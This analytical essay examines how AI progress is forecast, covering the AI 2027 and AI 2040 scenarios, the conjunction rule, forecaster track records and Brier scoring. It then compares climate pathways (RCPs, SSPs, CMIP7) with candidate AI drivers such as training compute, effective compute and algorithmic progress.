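The date in the title caused a similar misunderstanding. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and there is an 80% chance that AGI doesn't arrive in 2027. Anyone writing a dated story has to choose a year, and the most likely one is a reasonable choice, but the title doesn't show how probable the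 other outcomes are.

The median forecasts of the story's main authors moved later after publication, then earlier again in 2026. Their research group, the AI Futures Project, said that AI agents had improved at coding faster than expected. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon AI would need to automate coding, from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, this change alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier.

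### The conjunction rule

A long story is unlikely to come true in full, even if every step in it is likely. The conjunction rule states that two events together can't be more probable than either one alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The probability that a whole chain of events happens is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. If each of ten steps has a probability of 80%, the chain has a probability of about 11%. Even at 95% per step, it is only about 60%.

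People's intuitions often violate this rule. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested it in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), partly on 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second outcome requires the suspension too, so it can't be more likely than the suspension alone. But the average estimate was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension, and only 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to believe.

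This result supports Morgan and Keith's warning about storylines, and it applies to AI 2027. But the rule doesn't show that the story's main prediction is unlikely. AI systems could become superhuman by many other routes, and the chance of that outcome is the total across all routes, including the one in the story. A reader who rejects the outcome because one step seems far-fetched is making the opposite mistake from the one Tversky and Kahneman's analysts made.

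Kokotajlo and colleagues know that their scenario is one possible future among many. They argue that writing out the whole picture helps them notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss, and can change their minds about how likely something is. They compare it to the US military's war games about Taiwan. Concrete claims also let others check later who was right. Kokotajlo wrote a similar scenario in 2021, in which he made many errors but correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million.

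These are good reasons to write a detailed story, but they don't justify leaving out probabilities. Kokotajlo and colleagues could have given a probability for each major step, which would have made it harder for readers to mistake the story for a single confident prediction.

### The model behind the dates

Kokotajlo and colleagues based the dates partly on a model of when AI systems would become superhuman coders. In 2025, titotal criticised this model at length. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the story, had given a 45% chance that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. titotal objected that the curve for this case was arbitrary and had too much influence on the result.

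The shape of the curve also affects how much the starting value matters. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. A horizon of one hour then reaches 1,000 hours after 33 months, and a horizon of one minute does so after 41 months. Starting 60 times lower adds only eight months, compared with 30 months if every doubling took five months. The choice of curve therefore affects the date much more than the measurements of current AI systems do.

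Lifland agreed that the choice was fairly arbitrary and that the model should ideally have included several curves, but he found titotal's alternative less plausible. He replied that without built-in acceleration, superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, though still more than 10% likely if one accepted the rest of the model. The date therefore depended heavily on a judgement about the shape of future growth. The AI Futures Project has since replaced the model.

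### Grading the story

The AI Futures Project has also compared the story with actual events. It first estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the story's pace, and later at closer to 75%. An event that the story places two years after its April 2025 publication would happen in May 2028 at 65% of the pace, or in December 2027 at 75%.

Todd (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, giving a range of 70% to 90% and calling AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

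The story is set in the year its authors thought most likely, and their medians were later, so a pace below 100% is roughly what one should expect. But the estimates of pace cover only the early part of the story. The more dramatic claims, about AI systems that take over AI research and then escape human control, are still untested, and a good record on the pace of progress in 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence for them.

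### When a forecast is also a recommendation

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe AI 2027 as an attempt at accurate prediction, not a recommendation. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, AI 2040, is harder to classify as either. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and humanity hands over control to AI systems in 2040.

In July 2026, a critic who had been a paid consultant on AI 2040 described it as an optimistic forecast, something between a prediction and a set of recommendations. Such a forecast can show how the parts of a good future might fit together, but readers can't tell whether its authors want a particular event or included it only because they thought nothing better was realistic. The handover in 2040 could be the best outcome they can imagine, the most likely of the good ones, or the easiest to persuade people to accept. The critic wanted a far slower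 handover and had advised the project to remove all dates after the agreement.

The critic also worried about the political effect. If even people who want AI development to slow down publish a plan with rapid progress and an early handover, slower plans may start to look unrealistic. Climate forecasters face the same difficulty, because a forecast can influence the decisions it depends on.

One reader replied that appendices to AI 2040 discuss how plausible and desirable its policies are, but many people will remember only the title. Another reader asked for a probability, which would help. AI 2040 could state that its plan has, say, a 5% chance and is the preferred outcome among those at least that likely. That would clearly distinguish the preferred outcome from the expected one.

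### How forecasters have done so far

Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from several groups with about 18 months of AI progress. He found that nearly everyone had underestimated it, superforecasters and the public most and AI experts somewhat less. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic. According to Todd, people would have done quite well by assuming that whatever company leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

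The errors were largest in mathematics. In 2025, the LEAP panel's median expert predicted that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by 2030. Todd predicted 97% for 2030 and 32% for the end of 2026. AI systems reached 94% by September 2026. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. An AI system seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, but mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof.

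Forecasts about the wider economy held up better. Most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and there haven't been any. A forecaster can therefore greatly underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right about its economic effects.

Todd attributes his errors partly to his choice of trend. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Superforecasters have since adjusted too, and in spring 2026 their median forecast for when AI systems would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median.

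These results don't show that the slow forecasts were unreasonable at the time. Five of Todd's own forecasts were formal enough to score, and three of the outcomes fell within his intervals. LEAP usually asks for a range that should contain the outcome half the time, and if Todd used that range, three out of five is about right. Both of the forecasts that missed were too slow, but questions about maths, coding and revenue all depend on the pace of AI progress. If that pace is surprising, many forecasts will be wrong together, so they shouldn't count as independent failures.

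A group's record also depends on who is in it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. If a group like this does well in a period of fast progress, its members may have good judgement, or they may simply have already expected fast progress. Only a period of slower progress would help distinguish these explanations.

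### Which forecasts can anyone score?

If a forecast includes probabilities, readers can score it even though the outcome was uncertain. The Brier score, a common method, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened (1 for the scenario closer to reality, 0 for the other), so lower is better. In the small example, the forecaster gave Fast 60% and Slow 40%. If reality is closer to Fast, the score is (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.32. If it is closer to Slow, the score is 0.72. Someone who gave each scenario 50% would score 0.5 either way. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Readers can learn little from one result, since a 40% event happens often, but with many results they can check whether someone's 40% events happen about 40% of the time.

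| Form of forecast | What others can check |
|---|---|
| Scenarios without probabilities | Whether any description fits, but not how good the forecast was |
| A dated story | Each dated claim and the overall pace, but not how confident the authors should have been |
| A trajectory without a band | The size of the error at each date |
| A trajectory with a band | The error, and how often outcomes fall within the band |
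| Bins with probabilities | The full set of probabilities |
| Probabilities for the closest scenario | The full set of probabilities, once someone decides which scenario is closest |

The OECD and British scenario sets are in the first row. Whether AI progress stalled in 2027 or took off, Hobbs and colleagues could fairly say they had called that outcome plausible. This protects them from being wrong, but it also means nobody can use the result to judge whether to trust their next set.

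The OECD could keep its four scenarios as written and ask its experts which one the best AI systems of 2030 will most resemble. It could announce in advance how it will measure how close the systems are to each scenario, for example by adding up the differences across its nine capability scores. Its own 2030 ratings would then determine the answer, and nobody would have to guess how a panel might vote.

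## How do climate scientists design their pathways?

Climate researchers also present the future as a few named cases, but each case is a full course over time, which they call a pathway and use as an input to models. A pathway can describe any link in a chain of causes: societies burn fuel and clear land, this releases greenhouse gases, the gases build up in the air and trap heat, and the planet warms. Researchers have to choose which link to start from. In 2000 they started from stories about society, in 2009 from the amount of heat trapped, and in 2026 from emissions.

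### From emissions to warming

People emit about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO₂) a year. Oceans and plants absorb a little over half. Every 7.8 billion tonnes that stay in the air raise the concentration by one part per million (ppm), so it rises by about 40 × 0.45 / 7.8 = 2.3 ppm a year. Nobody knows exactly how much oceans and plants will absorb as the planet warms, so the same emissions could lead to different concentrations.

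The next link is radiative forcing. Moss, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment*, define it as the change in the balance between incoming and outgoing radiation that results from changes in the atmosphere, such as more CO₂. The unit is watts per square metre (W/m²). For CO₂, the usual approximation is

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

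where C is the new concentration and C₀ the old one, usually the pre-industrial level of about 280 ppm. Doubling the concentration gives 5.35 × ln 2 = 3.7 W/m², whatever the starting level. Because of the logarithm, each extra tonne matters a little less than the one before. Adding 100 ppm to 280 gives a forcing of 1.6 W/m², but adding 100 ppm to 560 gives only another 0.9.

To get from forcing to temperature, researchers use the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO₂:

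eventual warming = sensitivity × forcing / 3.7

*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) uses 841 versions of a simple climate model, which together match the sensitivity range the IPCC assessed. Their median sensitivity is 3°C, and 90% have a sensitivity between 2.0 and 5.1°C. A forcing of 4.5 W/m² would therefore eventually warm the planet by about 3.6°C, with a range of 2.4 to 6.2°C.

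The formula gives the eventual warming, which takes centuries because the oceans warm slowly. For 8.5 W/m², it gives 6.9°C, but Hausfather calculates that on the pathway that reaches this forcing in 2100, the planet has warmed by only 4.9°C by then.

In the chain, forcing comes after the uncertainty about people's behaviour and before the uncertainty about the climate's sensitivity. If researchers agree on a few levels of forcing, economists can study how societies might reach them while physicists study how the climate would respond, and neither group has to wait for the other.

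### Starting in the middle of the chain

Researchers used to work in sequence. Economists and energy modellers estimated emissions from storylines, climate modellers used those emissions to project the climate, and only then could others study the effects on harvests or coastlines. According to Moss and colleagues' timeline, the impact results in the IPCC's 2001 report still relied on scenarios from 1992, even though a newer set was already out. Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, adds that changing an early step meant running the simulation again.

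For the next set, researchers began with the middle step and released four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) in 2009. Each RCP gives greenhouse gas concentrations, air pollution and land use over time, and is named for its approximate radiative forcing in 2100.

The organisers chose the RCPs from published scenarios. They reviewed 324, and 37 of these, from seven modelling teams, met their criteria. The published forcing levels for 2100 ranged from about 2.5 W/m² to between 8 and 9 W/m² or more. The organisers wanted pathways that covered this range, were few enough for modelling groups to run, and were about 2 W/m² apart so that the results would be distinguishable. They also wanted an even number of pathways so that there would be no obvious middle one.

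RCCAP's reference page *Representative Concentration Pathways* lists each pathway's CO₂ equivalent, which is the concentration of CO₂ that would cause the same forcing as all the gases and particles together. Putting these values into the formula reproduces the pathways' labels, except for RCP2.6, whose listed value is for its peak.

| Pathway | Course of the forcing | CO₂ equivalent | Forcing from the formula | Place among published scenarios |
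|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCP2.6 | Peaks at about 3 W/m², then falls to 2.6 by 2100 | 490 ppm | 3.0 W/m² | Among the lowest, with strict climate policy |
| RCP4.5 | Levels off soon after 2100 | 650 ppm | 4.5 W/m² | Similar to many scenarios with climate policy |
| RCP6.0 | Levels off soon after 2100 | 850 ppm | 5.9 W/m² | Similar to many scenarios without climate policy |
| RCP8.5 | Still rising in 2100 | 1,370 ppm | 8.5 W/m² | Near the 90th percentile of those without climate policy |

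Climate modellers could start work as soon as they had these numbers, because the physics depends on how much CO₂ is in the air, not on why people put it there. In the RealClimate blog post *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, Gavin Schmidt (2026) recalls that the teams didn't have time to start from scratch, so they split up the task and left the social storylines for later. The storylines weren't ready for climate modellers to use until the next round of simulations, in about 2016 to 2019.

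Starting in the middle made the pathways harder to compare, because each RCP came from a different team's model, with its own assumptions about society. RCP8.5 assumed high population growth and low incomes in developing countries, while the other three made more average assumptions. Forests expand in RCP4.5 because its modellers assumed that governments would pay to store carbon in them, while cropland expands in RCP2.6 to grow fuel. Climate policy therefore explains only part of the difference between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5.

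### Five storylines

The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) filled the gap. Brian O'Neill and colleagues set out the framework in 2014 and published the full storylines in 2017. Keywan Riahi and colleagues published the matching figures for energy, land use and emissions the same year. The five storylines differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and to adapt to a changed climate.

| Storyline | What the world is like | Difficulty of cutting emissions | Difficulty of adapting |
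|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, Sustainability | Countries cooperate and people use fewer resources | Low | Low |
| SSP2, Middle of the road | Current trends broadly continue | Medium | Medium |
| SSP3, Regional rivalry | Nationalism grows and cooperation breaks down | High | High |
| SSP4, Inequality | A rich minority has advanced technology, and many people stay poor | Low | High |
| SSP5, Fossil-fuelled development | Economies grow fast by burning coal, oil and gas | High | Low |

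Climate modellers need a storyline expressed in numbers before they can use it. Integrated assessment models produce these numbers by simulating population, the economy, energy and land use together. Moss and colleagues explain that the models typically divide the world into a dozen or more regions and move forward in steps of about ten years.

A simple identity shows what the models have to work out:

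CO₂ emissions = people × income per person × energy per dollar of income × CO₂ per unit of energy

Suppose there are 10 billion people with an average income of $30,000, each dollar of income takes 3 megajoules of energy, and each megajoule releases 60 grams of CO₂. Emissions are then 54 billion tonnes a year. If cleaner energy cuts the CO₂ per megajoule to 20 grams, emissions fall to 18 billion tonnes. The identity only multiplies these factors together, whereas an integrated assessment model also estimates how they affect each other, for example how much less energy people use when it becomes more expensive. These estimates differ between models, so several teams model the same storyline and the organisers choose one result, called the marker, for climate modellers to use.

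### The scenario matrix

Researchers cross the five storylines with levels of forcing to form a matrix. A team first runs its integrated assessment model on a storyline with no new climate policy to get a baseline. It then adds policies, usually a price on carbon, and tightens them until the forcing in 2100 falls to a chosen level. SSP1-2.6, for example, combines the first storyline with a forcing of 2.6 W/m².

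Running a full climate model is expensive, so the modellers selected only eight of the combinations for the round that used the SSPs:

| Forcing in 2100 | SSP1 | SSP2 | SSP3 | SSP4 | SSP5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 W/m² | | | | | Selected |
| 7.0 W/m² | | | Selected | | |
| 6.0 W/m² | | | | Selected | |
| 4.5 W/m² | | Selected | | | |
| 3.4 W/m² | | | | Selected | Selected |
| 2.6 W/m² | Selected | | | | |
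| 1.9 W/m² | Selected | | | | |

The teams could not fill some of the empty cells. Only the SSP5 baseline reached 8.5 W/m², and no team could bring forcing down to 2.6 W/m² in a world as divided as SSP3.

Researchers can still study many of the other combinations by borrowing a climate from another column. To see how a divided world would cope with moderate warming, they can combine the society of SSP3 with the climate simulated for SSP2-4.5. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) defend this borrowing in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, which sets out the newest scenarios. CO₂ spreads evenly through the air, so its effect on the climate is the same whichever country emits it. Air pollution and land use do have local effects, but climate models disagree about those effects.

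The baselines leave out new climate policy so that researchers can measure what a policy would achieve. If SSP2 already included a high carbon tax, a team that added another tax would learn only the difference between two policies. Researchers also couldn't use the same storyline for both high and low levels of forcing.

The teams leave out climate damage for a similar reason. Other researchers use the scenarios to estimate that damage, so they would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. Van Vuuren and colleagues add that integrated assessment models cover only some kinds of damage. In SSP5-8.5, economies therefore keep growing through more than 4°C of warming as if it did no harm. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that their own scenarios are plausible only if one assumes no climate damage, which matters most for the highest scenario.

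### How the highest pathway became "business as usual"

A baseline without climate policy is useful for comparison, but readers can easily mistake it for a forecast, as happened with RCP8.5. It was the only one of the four RCPs without climate policy, so it was the natural choice for showing what policy could prevent. Its developers meant it as a high-emissions scenario, but scientific and popular publications widely described it as "business as usual" (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2021). Most published scenarios without climate policy had emissions closer to those of RCP6.0 by the end of the century.

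In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (January 2020), Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome and argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy. Scientific American reported another concern, that unreasonably high scenarios could make targets like those of the Paris Agreement look less achievable than they are.

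The climate scientist Michael Mann replied the same day in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020). He contrasted the roughly 3°C of warming that Hausfather expected from "business as usual" with the 3 to 5°C usually cited from past IPCC projections. But those projections depended on emissions scenarios like the one in dispute, so they can't show how likely that scenario is.

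Later that year, Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues argued that the world's cumulative CO₂ emissions had closely followed RCP8.5. That match is weak evidence about 2100, because the pathways differ little in their early years. When others applied the same test to the newer pathways, SSP2-4.5 and SSP4-6.0 matched near-term emissions much better than SSP5-8.5.

In *BAU wow wow* (2020), Gavin Schmidt didn't object to dropping the term "business as usual", as the IPCC had already suggested, but he didn't consider the change very substantive. In 2026 he defended the high pathway as an experiment. For example, to estimate what a world 4°C warmer would be like, the IPCC averaged the results of many models when they reached 4°C, and in practice enough models reached it only under SSP5-8.5. High forcing also makes the effects of warming easier to distinguish from natural variation, and it can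 partly make up for models that respond too weakly. When researchers simulated the Greenland ice sheet, none of their models melted it as fast as it was actually melting, even with RCP8.5 forcing.

In a comment on Gavin Schmidt's post, the policy researcher Roger Pielke Jr., a prominent critic of RCP8.5, agreed that extreme exploratory scenarios have many legitimate scientific uses, so the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Researchers can use RCP8.5 to study how ice sheets respond to extreme heat whether or not the pathway is likely, but if they use it to estimate how much damage a city should expect by 2100, they also need to state how likely it is.

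One of Schmidt's arguments would also apply to the second kind of study. He argues that lower emissions could have similar impacts if the climate is more sensitive than expected or if oceans and plants absorb less CO₂. This is possible, but Hausfather's results suggest that the difference is very unlikely to disappear by 2100. In the highest of the new scenarios, only 5% of his simulations exceed 4.4°C by then, still below the median of about 4.6°C for SSP5-8.5.

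### The replacement

Van Vuuren and colleagues published the design of the new set of pathways in April 2026. The pathways are for the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7), in which research groups around the world run the same experiments on their own climate models. Van Vuuren and colleagues judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 have become implausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends. Some of the lowest old pathways are also out of date, because they had emissions falling after 2020, which didn't happen.

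Hausfather ran the seven new scenarios through his simple model. Negative emissions in the table mean that people remove more CO₂ from the air than they emit.

| Scenario | Course | Net CO₂ in 2100, billion tonnes a year | Warming in 2100, with 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 55 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | Like High until mid-century, then deep cuts | −1 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
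| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 34 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium until 2040, then cuts | −9 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | −9 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | Late action, then large-scale CO₂ removal | −25 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | The fastest cuts the designers consider plausible | −6 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

The highest pathways of the three previous generations all led to between 4.6 and 4.9°C of warming in 2100, so the drop to 3.3°C is large. Hausfather attributes only part of it to progress. The gap between SSP5-8.5 and a world with today's policies is about 1.7°C, of which he credits roughly 0.7°C to real reductions in emissions. The rest exists because the old pathway was never particularly likely. The 0.7°C is rough because it depends on what would have happened without the reductions. Skeptical Science's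 *On the death of RCP8.5* says this is impossible to know precisely and warns against assuming that emissions would have followed RCP8.5.

Two pairs of scenarios show why the designers specify a whole path rather than just an endpoint. High-to-Low and Medium have almost the same warming in 2100. By then, net emissions have stopped in High-to-Low but continue at 34 billion tonnes a year in Medium, which Hausfather finds has a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. Low-to-Negative and Very Low also end the century with similar warming, but Low-to-Negative gets hotter before cooling. The designers included it partly to find out which kinds of damage are reversible. It relies on removing 2,360 billion tonnes of CO₂ by 2150, compared with 655 billion in Very Low.

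The new names refer to emissions because the scenarios no longer fix the forcing. Modelling groups used to receive the same CO₂ concentrations, which left out the uncertainty about how much CO₂ oceans and plants will absorb. Most groups will now start from CO₂ emissions and let their models calculate the concentrations. The results for a single scenario may therefore spread more widely, but they will represent the real uncertainty better. To separate the effects, Van Vuuren and colleagues ask these groups to run the Medium scenario with fixed concentrations as well.

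The new set also has no baseline without climate policy. The benchmark for comparison is now Medium, which keeps existing policies and leaves out pledges not yet backed by policy. Van Vuuren and colleagues say readers shouldn't treat it as the most likely outcome. Like the IPCC in 2000, they give no probabilities for any scenario, because the necessary judgements are "not widely shared across the community". They do expect the scenarios at either end to be less likely than those in between, since they designed High and Very Low to mark the upper and lower limits of what is plausible.

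Critics can still argue about whether High is plausible. Pielke objects that RCP8.5 assumed a return to coal that would have required five times the proven reserves, and he sees the same assumption in High. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that High uses considerably more fossil fuel than the world's known reserves. They reply that reserves include only deposits worth extracting at current prices with current technology, and that High stays well below estimates of everything in the ground. The fuel may therefore exist, but people would also need a reason to extract it when solar and wind power are cheap. Van Vuuren and colleagues suggest shortages of materials for turbines and batteries, local opposition to wind farms, and governments that put national energy security first.

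Schmidt points out that every round of simulations since the 1990s has had new scenarios, because they have to be consistent with what has happened since the last ones. He therefore rejects the view of some commentators that the new set is an admission that the old one was wrong. He is more concerned that banks and consultants have used the pathways as predictions, and that updating them seems to take a decade. The SSP simulations used historical data up to about 2015, and by the time modellers finished running them in 2020, the first five years they projected had already happened. The new scenarios match recorded emissions up to 2023. Schmidt thinks the pathways could be updated every year if funders made it a priority.

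## Which parts of the climate method carry over to AI?

Some AI forecasters already borrow from climate research. The Centre for Future Generations names the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways as one inspiration for its scenarios. Like the climate teams, it listed the forces at work before writing any stories, and it tried to set each technological future within wider patterns of governance and inequality. But its scenarios have no counterpart to radiative forcing, the quantity that lets economists and physicists work separately on the same pathway. Several measures of AI come close to serving this purpose, but each has a shortcoming that limits how much of the climate method forecasters can copy.

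### What makes forcing useful

Climate researchers rely on four properties of forcing:

- It has one physical unit, watts per square metre, which means the same thing in every country and every year.
- Different causes roughly add up in it. Researchers can add the effect of methane to that of carbon dioxide (CO₂) and subtract the cooling effect of some air pollution.
- A law that doesn't depend on society links it to warming, within a known range. Doubling CO₂ eventually warms the planet by about 2 to 5°C under any government.
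- Researchers can prescribe it from outside the climate model, because the physics is the same whatever put the gases in the air.

An AI counterpart would allow a similar division of labour. Economists and lawyers could study how investment, chip supply and regulation might lead to a given level in 2030, while computer scientists study what AI systems could do at that level.

### Four candidates

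The obvious candidates are training compute (the number of calculations used to train a system), effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms), a capability index such as Epoch's, and METR's time horizon.

| | One fixed unit | Causes add up | Known link to what AI can do | Can be set from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, calculations | Leaves out algorithms and data | Differs by developer and year | Mostly |
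| Effective compute | Only relative to a chosen algorithm | They multiply, but gains overlap | Fairly regular so far | Only in part |
| Capability index | Arbitrary zero and unit | Combines results, not causes | It is the outcome | No |
| Time horizon | Hours, but they differ by type of task | Measures results, not causes | It is the outcome | No |

The index and the time horizon fail for the same reason. They measure what AI systems can do, so their counterpart in climate research is temperature. A forecaster who prescribes an index score of 200 for 2030 has assumed the result that the forecast should produce. The scale of the index is also a matter of choice, because the model behind it, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) present in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fits the data equally well if one stretches the scale or adds a constant to every score. They also found that the index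 predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizons well (an R² of 0.85), so the two seem to measure much the same thing.

Among the inputs to AI forecasts, training compute is the closest to a physical quantity. Companies decide how much to buy, and a government could cap it. The Centre for Future Generations sets compute growth separately for each scenario. The compute used in the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in the slowest scenario and 3.5 in the fastest, and growth then declines at different rates.

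A tonne of CO₂ has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, but the same amount of compute can produce different levels of capability at different developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability differs by a factor of up to 61 between developers. The Centre for Future Generations also warns that compute and capability don't necessarily rise together in its scenarios, because developers may have better algorithms or may prefer reliable products to more capable ones.

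The same analysis also contains the best argument for using training compute alone. Compute at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while algorithmic improvements that all developers shared contributed a factor of only 7.5. If that is right, a forecaster interested only in the best systems could ignore most algorithmic progress. But most other estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher, so effective compute is the strongest candidate.

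### How fast do algorithms improve?

An algorithmic gain of 3 times a year means developers need only a third as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the published estimates. In the best-known one, from 2024, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a gain of 3 times a year for language models released between 2012 and 2023. Later estimates range from 1.6 times a year in Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* to 60 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

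| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | | Gains with the amount of data and the model size held fixed |
| The 2024 estimate | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | The first stage of training, on large amounts of text |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | Mostly the first stage |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | All training |
| MIRI | | 16 to 60 | Catching up with a level someone has already reached |

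Part of the disagreement is about what to count. MIRI's figures track the systems that reach a given level with the least training compute. These systems can learn from the output of larger ones, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the computation. Distillation reduces the computation needed for existing abilities but doesn't by itself produce new ones, so the speed at which these systems catch up is a poor guide to how fast the best systems improve.

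Companies now also improve their data by filtering and rewriting training text and by paying for practice tasks on which models learn by trial and error. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Gundlach's low figure, which is for a fixed amount of data and a fixed model size, may leave out some of these gains.

### Effective compute over four years

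Even modest disagreements about the yearly gain become very large over a few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training compute at about 5 times a year for the largest models. If that continues and algorithms add a factor of 3, effective compute grows 15 times a year. Over four years that is

(5 × 3)⁴ = 15⁴ ≈ 50,000

With a factor of 6 instead, it is 30⁴ = 810,000. The table adds the ends of the range that Ho and colleagues found.

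| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 5 | About 600 |
| 3 | 15 | About 50,000 |
| 6 | 30 | 810,000 |
| 50 | 250 | About 4 billion |

The highest result is more than six million times the lowest, although every row has the same growth in training compute. Other papers also start from a different figure for hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the yearly gains from cheaper chips (1.5 times), growing investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms to get a deliberately cautious total of about 10 times a year, or only 10,000 times over four years.

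These numbers are less bad than they look, because capability rises with the logarithm of compute. Some of the error also cancels out because of how Ho and colleagues measured the algorithmic gain. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much capability rises with compute alone. They then attributed the rest of the rise in the best models' scores to algorithms.

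The next table converts their results to Epoch's index, on which GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It assumes that training compute grows fivefold each year.

| Model family | Index points for ten times the compute | Algorithmic gain per year | Effective compute over four years | Rise in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 11.0 | 4 | 160,000 times | 57 points |
| Llama | 9.9 | 5 | 390,000 times | 55 points |
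| Llama 3.1 | 6.6 | 20 | 100 million times | 53 points |

The estimates of effective compute differ by a factor of 625, but the rise in the index is almost the same in every row and close to the 56 points that Epoch's trend of 14 points a year would give. This is because the calculation attributes to algorithms whatever part of the observed rise compute doesn't explain, so the total stays the same.

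Climate researchers can calculate forcing from the gases in the air without using temperature data, but nobody can yet calculate effective compute without using capability data. As long as all the trends continue, effective compute therefore adds little to a direct extrapolation of the capability index. Forecasters also can't combine the algorithmic gain from one study with the effect of compute from another. For example, combining a gain of 20 with Llama 2's 11 points would give 88 points in four years.

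A driver is more useful for estimating what happens when one cause changes. If training compute stopped growing, the three families imply a rise of 26 to 34 points over four years from algorithms alone, about half to two-thirds of the rise they imply if compute keeps growing. But this assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without larger training runs.

### Gains that depend on scale

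That assumption may be wrong. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without various improvements. A Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Its advantage therefore grew with the size of the training run. They estimate that the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023.

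This makes the unit of effective compute depend on which design is the reference. Suppose a new design's advantage over an old one doubles whenever training compute rises tenfold, and nobody has invented anything since the switch to the new design. If compute grows fivefold each year, progress is about 62% a year measured against the old design, but zero measured against the new one. Forcing doesn't have this problem, because a watt is the same whichever gas traps the heat.

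The gains also can't simply be multiplied together. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested one by one, efficiency rose by a factor of 7.9, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7. Climate researchers have to correct for overlaps between gases too, but here multiplying overstates the combined gain by almost a factor of three.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show what scale dependence could do to a forecast. Instead of multiplying algorithmic efficiency A by training compute T, they consider an extreme case:

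capability = min(A, T) × T

The expression min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. If T stays at 100 while A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000 because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. A forecaster who multiplied A by T would have expected a tenfold rise.

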